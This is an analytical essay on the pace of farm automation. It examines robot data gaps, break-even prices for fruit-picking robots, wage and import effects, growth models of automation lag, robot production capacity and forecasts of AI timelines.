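The most common argument for slow progress is that robots have too little training data. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg gives the best-known version in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video combined with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the largest such dataset reported at the time held about one year of data. Developers had collected it in under a year, and Goldberg calculated that collecting a dataset the size of ChatGPT's at the same rate would take 100,000 years.

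The calculation assumes that collection never speeds up, but it already has. Generalist's 500,000 hours equal about 57 years, leaving a gap of roughly 1,750 times. Closing it would take about 11 years if the amount of data doubled every year, or just over 3 if it grew tenfold. Generalist's data include recordings of people handling objects, so they aren't quite the robot data Goldberg had in mind. Robots may also need much less data than language models, because pretraining on text and images already covers part of what they have to learn. GEN-1's 99% on simple tasks supports this. But Holson estimates that each step towards handling new situations takes about ten times as much data, so harder tasks could quickly offset these gains.

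Simulation could fill the gap cheaply, but it works much better for teaching robots to walk and run than to handle objects. Almost every maker of humanoid robots teaches them to walk in simulation, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reported that two humanoids beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record in August 2026. Manipulation depends on friction and tiny deformations that simulators reproduce badly. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained a model on 5,704 hours of simulated handling in 94,200 environments, and it could put a real apple on a plate. They focused on rigid and hinged objects and described cloth, rope and food as an open challenge.

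Goldberg's solution is to use conventional engineering to get robots working at narrow tasks, then learn from the data they collect. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Roboticists disagree about whether data or engineering matters more, according to The Robot Report, but Ambi uses both.

### Touch

Human hands are full of sensors, but Holson calls robotic touch technology expensive, delicate and far less advanced than cameras. Physical Intelligence's robots used a key and spread peanut butter with cameras alone, though he had expected both tasks to require a sense of force. A wrist camera shows the rubber fingertips and the object deforming, so the model can roughly estimate how hard the robot is pressing. In the strawberry trial in Beijing, π0.5 did much worse without its wrist camera, which fits this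 explanation.

Cameras will therefore probably be enough for more tasks than roboticists used to think. They are less likely to be enough for boning beef, because the knife cuts inside the meat, where a camera can't see it.

### Farm conditions missing from the tests

None of the 14 tasks in the Epoch AI assessment involves a crop or a farm animal. The closest is watering houseplants, where one robot poured water on the leaves. Nearly all the handling tests took place indoors or in simulation, with loose objects that stay still until the robot touches them. By contrast, a ripe pepper is attached to a plant that has to survive the picking and bear more fruit, and a cow can move or kick.

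Holson included three wet tasks because he thought they would require new abilities, and the hardest was washing a greasy pan. A robot in a berry field would have to work among wet leaves and mud. The outdoor tasks that Rivière and Denain rated were almost entirely navigation, so the ratings do not show whether an arm can grip fruit in wind or rain. Large language models usually run in distant data centres, so a robot that depends on one needs a good connection in the field, which not every farm has.

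Success is harder to measure when robots handle fragile produce. *RobotWorld* checks the simulated scene while the robot works, so its scores can't include a bruise that appears three days later. Food buyers would care more about that bruise than about whether the robot could also do unrelated tasks, such as stacking blocks.

Seasonal harvests also slow the kind of learning Goldberg recommends. A package-sorting robot can collect data all year, while a picking robot that works ten hours a day for a six-week harvest collects 420 hours of data. To gather as much data as Ambi has, growers would need about 460 robots for one season, or 46 robots for ten seasons. Moving the robots between regions would help, as would using them in greenhouses, where the harvest lasts much longer.

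## Cost studies: when a farm robot pays

A short harvest limits how much a picking robot can learn. It also limits the robot's financial return, because the grower pays for the machine all year but saves wages for only a few weeks. Economists express this trade-off as the robot's break-even price.

### Building the break-even price

Apple growers count their harvest in bins, so the calculation starts with one bin. Suppose that people charge w to pick it. A robot that picks the bin saves w but damages some of the fruit, which lowers the bin's value by c. It also leaves a share u of the crop on the trees. As with the snack tomatoes, the people who pick what is left may need a fraction x longer per bin. For each bin it picks, the robot leaves u/(1 − u) bins behind, so the gain per bin is

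g = w − c − x·w·u/(1 − u)

If the robot picks q bins an hour, and supervision and fuel cost s an hour, it earns q·g − s an hour. With H hours of use a year and yearly upkeep of M, the yearly gain is

G = H × (q·g − s) − M

The grower gets G in each of the L years that the machine lasts, but has to borrow the purchase price or give up the interest on it. At an interest rate i, the break-even price is

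P = G × (1 − (1 + i/12)^(−12L)) / i

At 5% interest and a ten-year life, the multiplier is 7.86, so a grower can pay nearly eight times the yearly gain.

### The Washington apple study

Charlton, Devadoss and colleagues (2025), in *Economic viability of robotic fruit harvesters to reduce large seasonal labor demands*, applied this method to Gala apples in Washington State. No company was selling an apple robot, so they calculated what a grower could afford to pay for one. They took growing costs from a 2019 budget for a 300-acre farm.

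Each of the robot's nine arms picks an apple every 5 seconds. The robot picks 60% of the crop, and workers pick the rest at 1.5 hours a bin and $18.79 an hour. One operator, paid 40% more, supervises two robots. The share of apples good enough to sell fresh is 80% for hand picking and 75% for the robot. The robot covers 40.5 acres a year.

Picking costs fall from $2,255 to $1,107 an acre, but revenue also falls by $999 an acre. After allowing for packing, fuel and maintenance, the grower gains $248 an acre, or about $10,000 a year on 40.5 acres. The break-even price for the robot is $79,046.

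Applying the formula above to the same inputs gives a breakdown of the costs. The amounts include the 10% that Charlton and colleagues add to running costs for overheads and interest.

| Per hour of picking | Amount |
|---|---|
| Saved on hand picking (3.08 bins at $31.07) | $95.78 |
| Lost to extra damage, after savings on packing | −$36.65 |
| Fuel and lubrication | −$23.96 |
| Operator | −$14.50 |
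| Gain | $20.67 |

Only about a fifth of the saving on hand picking is left at the end, so a modest change in any of the inputs has a large effect on the result. Charlton and colleagues calculated several such changes:

| Change from the baseline | Break-even price |
|---|---|
| None | $79,046 |
| Wages 25% higher | $179,734 |
| Extra damage of 2.5 percentage points instead of 5 | $169,841 |
| Extra damage of 7.5 points | −$11,749 |
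| 4 seconds per apple instead of 5 | $117,163 |
| One operator for each robot | $7,190 |
| Robot lasts 15 years | $106,020 |

For Honeycrisp, the robot loses $353 an acre and its break-even price is about −$112,000, meaning that someone would have to pay the grower to use it. Honeycrisp sells for more and bruises more easily, so damage costs the grower more. A gentler robot that damaged only 1.7 percentage points more fruit than people do would be worth $150,000.

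The baseline favors the robot in two ways. It assumes that people pick the leftover apples as fast as they would pick a full tree (x = 0). If they needed 20% longer, the break-even price would be only about $16,000, and at 25% it would be zero. It also assumes a faster robot than those in recent field tests. With nine arms and the other inputs unchanged, the break-even price falls to zero at about 7 seconds per apple. The Michigan State robot took 7.5 seconds per attempt, or more than 9 seconds per apple picked.

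The wage, however, is out of date. By 2024 Washington growers had to pay guest workers at least $19.25 an hour, or $24.06 with overheads. At that wage, the break-even price would be about $192,000. This is still well below the $300,000 that, according to Courtney, advanced.farm expected its apple harvester to cost eventually. In the Washington model, a $300,000 robot would break even if workers cost about $29 an hour.

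### Eight weeks or all year

In the baseline, the robot picks for about 630 hours a year. Two other cases assume that it works ten hours a day, seven days a week. In the first, it works for eight weeks a year, or 560 hours. In the second, it has equally valuable work for 50 weeks, or 3,500 hours. Heavy use should wear the robot out sooner, so the second case also assumes that it lasts five years instead of ten and that maintenance rises in proportion to the hours.

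| Use | Software as in the study | Software that avoids all extra damage |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks a year, ten-year life | $68,000 | $229,000 |
| Fifty weeks a year, five-year life | $237,000 | $804,000 |

Perfectly gentle picking more than triples the value of the eight-week robot. But the clumsier robot is worth slightly more than that if it works all year, even though it wears out in half the time. Neither improvement alone would justify a price of $300,000.

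An orchard has nothing to pick for 50 weeks of the year, so the owner would have to move the robot between regions or give it other jobs to keep it in use. Better AI could matter most for adding jobs. A model that let the same arms prune in winter and thin blossom in spring would lengthen the robot's working year, which might be worth more than a higher success rate on apples.

In a Dutch calculation, the cost of robot picking depends heavily on how much other work the robot does. Kortstee, van Dalfsen and Bondt, in *Economische validatie & innovatieadoptie*, estimated the cost of picking pears with a €150,000 robot arm at Wageningen, the Dutch agricultural university. The arm could pick 1.2 hectares in a three-week harvest, working 20 hours a day. They charged only 20% of its costs to the pears, assuming that pruning and other work would cover the rest. Robot picking still came to 14 cents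 a kilogram before supervision, compared with 10 cents by hand. Charging all the costs to the pears would raise this to 54 to 70 cents, depending on whether the 14 cents already include 4 cents for damage. Hand picking would also cost 14 cents if labour rose from €26 to €35 an hour.

Higher speed reduced the cost per kilogram of another Dutch robot, an apple picker, in the 2025 harvest, though it was still more expensive than hand picking (Tummers 2026, *Evaluation Report*). Its maker, Munckhof, says it picks an apple every 6.5 seconds and harvests about half of the crop (NXTGEN Hightech, *Robotisation requires a predictably structured orchard*). Munckhof aims for 3 to 4 seconds and 70% within three to four years. If these are speeds per arm, a nine-arm version would be worth about $14,000 in the Washington model at its current performance, and between $141,000 and $185,000 if Munckhof reaches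 its goal.

### Strawberries

Strawberries ripen over a much longer season than apples, but unevenly. *Robotic strawberry harvest is promising but will need improved technology* (Delbridge, 2021) models a 50-acre field on California's Central Coast with a season from April to October. The robot has 16 arms and costs $500,000, plus $50,000 a year in repairs and $50 an hour for an operator and packing. At 4.25% interest, the loan and repairs alone cost roughly $2,250 an acre each year. In the peak months the robot can't pick fast enough, so human crews pick part of the field. Over the season, the robot harvests only 10% to 50% of the berries.

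At the wages of the time, about $1.90 a tray, hand picking earned the grower $3,992 an acre. With a robot that took 10 seconds per berry and picked 70% of the ripe fruit, the grower lost $3,466 an acre. At that wage, the robot was more profitable than hand picking only in the best case Delbridge considered, 7 seconds per berry and 90% picked. If the robot picked 70%, wages would have to rise by about half for it to match hand picking. Sending a crew to pick what the robot missed usually improved returns, even when Delbridge assumed that these workers would want 150% of the normal piece rate.

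The Beijing greenhouse robot, at 8.3 seconds per attempt and 89% success, comes close to the case in which Delbridge found that a robot pays. But the 89% is a success rate per attempt, measured on tidy tabletops rather than open beds.

In 2025 the Florida company Harvest CROO announced that its field trials had matched human harvesting and shown commercial viability, according to The Packer's *Harvest CROO touts commercially viable automated strawberry harvesting*. ABC Action News reported that in 2025 the machine could, for the first time, collect as many strawberries as a human. If that means one machine does the work of one picker, the savings would fall far short of the machine's cost, because a picker who earns $30 an hour for 1,500 hours costs $45,000, less than Delbridge's allowance for repairs.

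### Wages, visas and raids

In the Washington model, each 1% change in the wage moves the break-even price by about $4,000. Until 2025, wage changes mostly raised that price. The minimum wage for guest workers in Florida rose 10% that year to $16.23 an hour, according to Specialty Crop Grower's *Autonomous Harvesters Key to Florida Strawberry Survival*. Employers also pay for the workers' housing and travel. Washington orchard managers told Charlton and colleagues that the fixed costs of hiring guest workers add about $4.50 an hour.

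Hampton reports in *Labor expenses push farmers to automate* that California has raised its minimum wage by 40% since 2016 and extended overtime pay to farmworkers after eight hours a day. Bruce Rominger, who grows processing tomatoes, bought a robotic transplanter in 2024 that needs four people instead of a crew of 30, and it paid for itself within two years. If it lasts ten years, he could have paid nearly four times as much and still broken even. Growers evidently buy machines quickly when the return is that high, but no picking robot offers anything similar.

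A new federal rule has cut the minimum pay for guest workers across the country. The rate for unskilled workers in California fell from $19.97 to $13.45 an hour, according to Legal Ruralism (2026), a blog on rural law. The United Farm Workers union sued. California's minimum wage of $16.90 limits the cut there to 15%, but in the Washington model a cut of that size would lower the break-even price by about $62,000, most of the baseline value. The uncertainty also matters, because a robot bought today has to justify its price over ten years, and a court or the next administration could reverse the rule long before then.

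Immigration enforcement makes workers scarcer. At least half of California's roughly 255,700 farmworkers are undocumented, according to Acevedo. In October 2025 the Labor Department warned in a filing that enforcement risked "supply shock-induced food shortages". A grower who can't find anyone to pick loses the fruit, so the formula above understates what a robot would be worth. In the Washington study, a bin picked by the robot brings in about $140 after packing and hauling costs, five times the wages for picking it. Tomato growers faced a similar threat in 1964, which helps to explain why they accepted such heavy losses from the first harvesters. For now, though, growers can replace many of the missing workers with guest workers, who are cheaper to hire under the new rule.

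### Imports

Higher wages make robots more attractive relative to hand picking, but they also make strawberries less profitable to grow. In Delbridge's model, a robot that picks 90% of the berries at 10 seconds each becomes more profitable than hand picking at a wage of $2.30 a tray, when the grower earns $131 an acre with the robot and $14 without it. A robot that picks 80% becomes the better option only at $2.70 a tray. Both methods then lose almost $4,000 an acre, so some growers would stop growing strawberries before it made sense to buy the robot.

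The model holds berry prices constant, so this result would be weaker if prices rose with wages. Imports make such a price rise less likely. Mexico's strawberry acreage grew between 2014 and 2018 while California's shrank. Hampton cites a study of Californian lettuce in which the cost of complying with regulations rose 64% between 2017 and 2024, while the price growers received rose by less than 1%. Large growers in the Salinas Valley are looking to move production to Peru, Chile and Mexico, according to the Social Science Research Council. A robot therefore has to compete with pickers in Mexico as well as California, and its break-even price is much lower in Mexico.

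### Interest and renting

Interest rates affect the break-even price less than wages do. Raising the rate from 5% to 8% lowers the Washington break-even price from $79,000 to about $69,000, and cutting the rate to 2% raises the price to about $91,000. Access to credit is probably a bigger obstacle than its cost. Washington State University's *2024 apple costs and returns production studies* found that the premium varieties Honeycrisp and Cosmic Crisp covered their cash costs and depreciation but lost money once the costs included what the grower's land, capital and time could have earned elsewhere. Orchards in that position have little money to spare for an untried machine.

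Renting avoids the large payment and lets several farms share a robot. Charlton and colleagues treat their $248 an acre as the most a grower could pay in yearly rent. If one machine could cover 81 acres instead of 40.5, its break-even price would slightly more than double, to $181,479, because the fixed maintenance cost is spread over more fruit. Renting a shared robot would suit small farms best, but they are also the most doubtful buyers. CBS News' *Automation in agriculture offers solutions for farmers* reported in 2024 that many were put off by high prices and by doubts that machines could do the job as well as people.

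But neighbouring orchards tend to ripen together, so their growers need the robot in the same weeks. A rental company can add hours of use only by extending the season, either by picking varieties that ripen at different times or by trucking machines to other regions. Neither the Washington figure for 81 acres nor the year-round example above includes transport costs.

### Replanting orchards

None of these break-even prices includes the cost of replanting an orchard with fruiting-wall trees. Growers often keep these trees no more than two feet deep and under about 12 feet tall, according to Choices (2025), an agricultural economics magazine. Munckhof's director, Han Smits, says that the tree has to adapt to the robot.

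Making orchards "robot-ready" is expensive on a national scale. In 2021 New Zealand's apple industry modelled an increase in such orchards from 13% to 35% of the planted area over five years. This would cost $900 million excluding land, according to B2B News' *A coolstore that runs on eight people*, almost as much as the sector's yearly exports of close to $940 million.

Only the cost of replanting early should count against the robot, because growers replace old trees anyway and narrow canopies also make human pickers faster. A grower can avoid most of that cost by waiting until the old trees are due for removal, but then the timing of adoption depends on the orchard's age rather than the quality of the software.

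### What happens to the workers

Researchers at UC Davis found that farm automation changes how people work without displacing them, because the machines still depend on human knowledge (Quinton 2026, *The Assumption About Farm Automation That May Be Wrong*). If this also holds for robots, the number of farm jobs would be a poor measure of how far automation has gone.

Some evidence from elsewhere supports this. In *Working like machines*, Siegmann, Ivosevic and Visser (2021) found that new technology in Dutch horticulture could create more jobs and more secure ones, though workers had to work harder and lost entitlements to rest. At Sierra Gold, a Californian tree nursery that Hampton visited, eight trained workers now pot young trees using a robotic line, a job that 12 used to do by hand. The nursery says the work is less strenuous and hopes this will attract younger people.

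But four of those 12 positions on the line are gone, and Rominger's transplanter needs four workers instead of 30. Guadalupe Gonzalez, who leads a crew in Napa's vineyards, told Hampton that people were working less because farmers increasingly choose machines. Individual crews can lose their work even when there is no displacement overall, because workers may find jobs elsewhere on the farm or in the region.

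Picking robots are the hardest to reconcile with the UC Davis finding. Hardly any farms use them, so the finding can't be based on much experience with them. Saved wages are also nearly all that a grower gains from buying one, so if the robot didn't reduce harvest labour, it would have no break-even price worth calculating. The Washington robot cuts picking labour from 120 hours an acre to about 56, including the operator's time. Checkers and haulers work another 64 hours an acre with or without the robot, so total harvest labour falls by 35%.

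## Economic models of slow physical automation and limits on robot production

The Washington study estimates the cost of one kind of robot for one crop. Economic models of physical automation across the whole economy mostly predict that it will be slow. One growth model implies a gap of about 81 years between the automation of cognitive and physical work. A separate cost estimate suggests that robots will take 40 years to become cheaper than people at a tenth of all job tasks. Limits on manufacturing could also delay the use of robots even after they work well.

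### A growth model in which computation is the only cost

In economist Pascual Restrepo's 2025 growth model, AI can do any human task given enough computing power. As computing power grows, AI takes over all the work that growth depends on, and workers' share of national income falls towards zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes one assumption so that replacing an hour of physical work takes far more computation than replacing an hour of cognitive work.

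In both versions, the amount of work done on a task is

X = L + Q/α

L is the hours of human labour, Q is the computing power spent on the task, and α is the number of arithmetic operations needed to replace one hour of labour. Machines can take over the whole task once the economy's computing power reaches αL. If computing power starts at Q0 and grows at a rate g, that happens after

t = ln(αL/Q0) / g

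In Bara's example, an hour of cognitive work costs 10^14 operations and an hour of physical work costs 10^21. Each task would take people a billion hours a year. Computing power starts at 10^22 operations a year and has a growth rate of 0.2, or about 22% a year. Machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92.1 years. Subtracting one date from the other removes L and Q0:

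gap = ln(αp/αc) / g

Here αp is the computation needed for physical work and αc the computation needed for cognitive work. The ratio αp/αc is 10^7, so with computing power growing at a continuous rate of 0.2 per year, the gap between cognitive and physical automation is ln(10^7)/0.2, or about 81 years. The gap would be about 23 years if computing power doubled every year, and about 12 years if better software also halved the computation needed for both kinds of work every year.

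| Cost ratio | Computing power grows 22% a year | Doubles every year | Doubles every year, and software needs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | 23 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| 10^4 | 46 years | 13 years | 7 years |
| 10^7 | 81 years | 23 years | 12 years |

The ratio has little evidence behind it. Bara's introduction gives a range of 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second for a language model's reasoning and 10^15 to 10^18 for dexterous manipulation or navigation. The ratio could be anything from 100 to 10 million, and the example uses the top of the range. Bara takes the cognitive figures from two posts on the LessWrong forum and the physical figures from Erdil's essay on Moravec's paradox, which Erdil called speculative.

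The dates in the example are even less reliable than the gap. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10^22 operations per second, but the example starts with 10^22 per year. Starting with Bara's figure, which is about 31.5 million times larger, would move both dates 86 years earlier and leave the gap at 81 years. Machines could then have taken over the cognitive task in about 1950 and could take over the physical one in about 2031.

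Milking robots contradict the assumption that physical work always needs 10^21 operations an hour, or about 3 × 10^17 a second. No computer reached even 10^15 operations a second in 1995, when Lely began selling its Astronaut milking robot. The robot needed little computation because the cow stood still in a stall and the arm only had to find four teats.

The model also assumes that the robot costs nothing. In the Washington apple study, by contrast, the costs of damaged fruit, fuel and the operator offset most of the savings on hand picking, and cheaper computation would not lower the fuel bill.

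The model also omits wages, and including them suggests a shorter gap. In Bara's example, output depends equally on cognitive and physical work. Once software does all the cognitive work, output grows about 10% a year and half of the income goes to the people who do the physical work. Their number stays constant, so their pay doubles about every seven years. In the Washington study, doubling the wage would raise a robot's break-even price from $79,000 to about $480,000, well above the $300,000 that advanced.farm expected its apple harvester to cost. Growers would have a strong reason to buy robots, and engineers to find methods that need less computation, decades before the date the model gives for automating physical work.

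Bara also assumes that some physical tasks could require infinite computation, which would leave them to people forever, but nothing in the record of farm robots supports this. The formula is still useful for checking other forecasts. For physical work to trail cognitive work by 80 years because of the computation needed, the ratio of physical to cognitive computing requirements would have to be very high and computing power would have to grow slowly.

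### How closely farm work matches robot capabilities

Exposure indices measure how closely the work in a job matches what a technology can do. They don't produce dates, but they show which jobs a technology could affect. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, scored 774 American occupations in four steps:

1. They used a language model to extract robot capabilities from 78 documents about robotics and merge them into 16. Four of these concern manipulation, including grasping and the handling of soft objects.
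2. A second language model rated how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 human abilities in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each of the 832 pairs got 20 ratings. Dexterous manipulation scored the maximum with finger dexterity, while flying and swimming scored zero with written comprehension.
3. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and added them up for each ability. Manual dexterity totals 7.00 out of a possible 16 and written expression 0.31.
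4. For each occupation, they averaged these totals, giving more weight to the abilities that matter most in the job. They then rescaled the results so that 0 is the average occupation and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

Farm work ranks near the top. The table compares some of the 22 job families with their scores on an older index of exposure to AI software.

| Job family | Exposure to robots | Exposure to AI software |
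|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 1.07 | −0.96 |
| Transportation and material moving | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production, which includes meat cutters | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | 1.45 |

Support activities for crop production, which include contract picking crews, rank sixth among 250 industries. The paper lists only the 20 highest-scoring and 20 lowest-scoring individual occupations, and neither farmworkers nor meat cutters are among them. Fishers and two kinds of logger are in the top 20 and raise the average for the farming family, so farmworkers may score below 1.07.

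Sartor and colleagues call their results an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work. They instructed the rating model to assume that the robot already had the capability, and to ignore cost, reliability and regulation. The scores therefore don't reflect, for example, how often a strawberry robot would crush the berries.

The ranking also mostly reflects how physical a job is. When Sartor and colleagues scored every physical and movement-related ability as 1 and every other ability as 0, the new ranking correlated at 0.93 with the original. A high score for farm work therefore adds little to the common knowledge that the work is physical.

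The index also treats the 16 capabilities as separate, so it can't represent a task such as fruit picking, which needs several at once. Removing touch and force sensing from the index changes the ranking less than removing any other capability, although butchers rely on touch to follow a bone.

Even for software, how well a technology suits a task poorly predicts how much it is used. Sartor and colleagues cite one study in which language models could complete about half of the tasks within their reach at average human quality, and another in which only 11% of S&P 500 firms had integrated AI deeply.

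### What robots have demonstrated and what they cost

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), by Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, covers 19,000 tasks in about 900 American occupations and starts from what robots have already demonstrated. According to a Korean news report on the study (최, 2026, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*), physical tasks take up 46% of working time and robots can do 74% of them, or 34% of all working hours.

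The 74% includes tasks that robots can do only in places built for them, such as assembly lines, as well as tasks they can do in fairly orderly places such as warehouses or unpredictable ones such as roads. By this standard, picking strawberries in a tidy greenhouse would probably count, but boning a beef forequarter probably would not.

The two indices give most jobs similar scores, with a correlation of 0.78 across the 774 occupations and 0.87 across the 22 job families, so farm and production work probably rank high on both. The scores differ most for jobs that require precision on a living body. Dentists and oral surgeons score high on the index by Sartor and colleagues, because their work resembles things robots might do, but near zero on Anthropic's, because no one has demonstrated a robot that can do the work. Skilled meat cutting could show a similar difference.

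According to Anthropic's index, robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, that share will reach 10% in 40 years. 최 adds that a further 20% fall in price would make robots cheaper for only 0.8% of working hours. Packing is one of the few jobs where robots already compete on cost. A robot can weld, but automating a welder's whole job, which includes moving heavy parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

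The 40-year estimate depends heavily on the price trend. If prices fall 3% a year, they drop by about 70% in 40 years. At 10% a year, the same drop would take about 12 years, and at 20%, less than six. Some robots have become cheaper much faster than 3% a year. Denain and Rivière (2026) report in Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that Chinese makers of four-legged robots have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90% and sell basic models for about $1,600.

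Farm robots have not followed that path. American dairy farmers now pay more for a milking box than they did between 2016 and 2021. General inflation explains part of the increase, but even assuming that farm robots will get 3% cheaper every year is optimistic. A four-legged robot is also a small machine that a factory can build by the thousand, whereas a dairy robot needs installation, a service network and often a rebuilt barn.

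Robot capabilities have also grown slowly. Anthropic estimates that over the past 50 years, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't do. At that pace, halving the remaining work takes 34 years. This is a discouraging base rate for automating beef boning, but most of those 50 years came before robot foundation models, and a long average would miss a recent acceleration.

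In *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, Sartor's co-author Neil Thompson (2026) also puts cost first, arguing that firms will hand work to AI when it is cheaper than a person and that demonstrating the technology won't be enough. Abundant's robot, for example, could pick apples, but not cheaply enough.

However, a robot can be worth buying even if it does only part of a job. The index in *Collaborative Robots in the Workplace* shows that robots designed to work alongside people have more potential outside manufacturing, in agriculture and hospitality, than other types of robot do. Inaho's tomato robots already share the work with people, which avoids the expense of automating every part of a job, as in the welding example.

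### How many robots factories can build

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots the world produced in 2025 and how fast output was growing:

| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

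Robotic arms matter most for farms because milking robots and most picking robots use them. Their output grows only about 9% a year, mainly because car and electronics factories, the largest customers, already use so many. Humanoid output is growing much faster, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière consider this growth too unusual to extrapolate with confidence.

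The part most likely to run short is the high-precision reducer, a set of gears that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger rotation so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. In the design that Denain and Rivière use, six are planetary reducers, for joints that carry weight, and four are of a type common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million of the other type each year. Either supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 output, if no other industry bought any.

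Dexterous hands would lower this ceiling. Each hand of Tesla's Optimus humanoid has roughly 50 actuators, the motorised units that move its joints, and designs like that could triple the number of reducers per robot. Fruit picking may not need such hands, since most picking robots use a suction cup or a simple gripper. A six-joint arm needs only about six reducers, so the reducers for one basic humanoid could supply three or four picking arms.

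Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027 and that money is no obstacle. This is a hypothetical, because robots that handle objects still do mostly simple jobs in controlled settings, as Epoch AI found. To estimate how fast factories could respond, they look at past emergencies:

| Case | Yearly growth in output before | Yearly growth after |
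|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold |

In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar shock could cut the doubling time for mature products such as robotic arms to between 10 and 16 months. But the rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing, even with government money and wartime urgency.

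The time needed to build factories sets the initial delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière estimate that building a factory in China would likely take six to nine months if cost were not a constraint. Western countries usually need two years or more, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six to ten months. To build 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

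Denain and Rivière consider output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, three years after the imagined shock. They find 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively, and more than 15 million possible only if nearly everything goes well. They assume that human engineers and workers run the expansion, though robots that help build robots could speed it up later.

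### How many robots could reach farms

Manufacturers could have built more milking robots if more farmers had wanted them. Between 2017 and 2022, the number of these robots grew by about 9,000 a year, equal to 1.6% of the robotic arms built worldwide in 2025.

Picking fruit and vegetables would take many more arms. American farms and their contractors employ about 520,000 crop, nursery and greenhouse labourers. If robots took over half of their work and it took four arms to replace one person, farms would need just over a million arms. Four is about the number of arms the Michigan State apple robot would need to match a good picker. If each arm lasted ten years, farms would have to buy about 104,000 a year, or 18% of world output in 2025.

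That is a lot of arms for an industry whose output currently grows by only about 50,000 a year. Running the robots 20 hours a day instead of eight would cut the number needed to about 42,000. If arm production doubled every 16 months from the end of 2027, it would pass 3 million a year by the end of 2030, although the wait for new factories would probably push that back by a year or two. A shortage of arms could therefore delay picking robots by a few years, which is short compared with the 17 to 50 years farm machines usually take to go from 10% to 90% adoption.

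Humanoids would be harder for growers to get. Denain and Rivière don't divide their estimates by industry, but the eight job families most exposed to robots in the tables by Sartor and colleagues, from construction to food service, have about 47 million American workers. Hired farm jobs are less than 3% of that total. Under the estimate that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable, farms worldwide would get 45,000 to 90,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2030 if they received 3% of those built. That is about as many each year as the total number of milking robots in use in 2022.

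Fruit growers would probably get less than a proportional share of robots while supply is short, because they can use one for only a few weeks a year. In the calculation based on the Washington study, a picking robot was worth more than three times as much with fifty weeks of work a year as with eight, so a warehouse that can keep a robot busy all year could easily outbid an orchard. Denain and Rivière name logistics, warehousing and light manufacturing as the most likely early markets.

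The farm-machinery maker AGCO plans to test Digit, a humanoid robot from Agility Robotics, in its own factories from 2027, according to Martin (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Bring New Era of Factory Innovation*. Digit will sort parts, stack items and move storage boxes, so it can work all year and won't handle produce that bruises. Dairies, greenhouses and meat plants also have work all year, so they could compete with warehouses for the first useful robots. Orchards would probably have to wait until supply caught up or rent machines that other industries had bought.

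## What forecasters have predicted

A shortage of robotic arms would probably delay farm robots by only a few years, so the lag depends mainly on when robots become good and cheap enough for farmers to want them. Expert panels, forecasting platforms and individual researchers have published dates for related events, mostly in office work, household robots or humanoids. The relevance of these forecasts to farming depends on how each one defines success.

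### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The main milestone was an AI system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The milestone counts as reached if more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

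The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, which puts their unconditional median around 2057.

A system could meet this standard while people still picked every strawberry. The standard is also far too high to show when the gap begins on farms, since software could take over 10% of farm desk work long before it outperformed nearly all professionals.

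Other surveys and collections of forecasts have similar limits. FutureSearch tracks when named forecasters expect most "purely cognitive labor" to be automated. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in early 2026. Economists and other groups surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* considered a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Because the scenario combines the two, it can't be used to estimate the gap between them.

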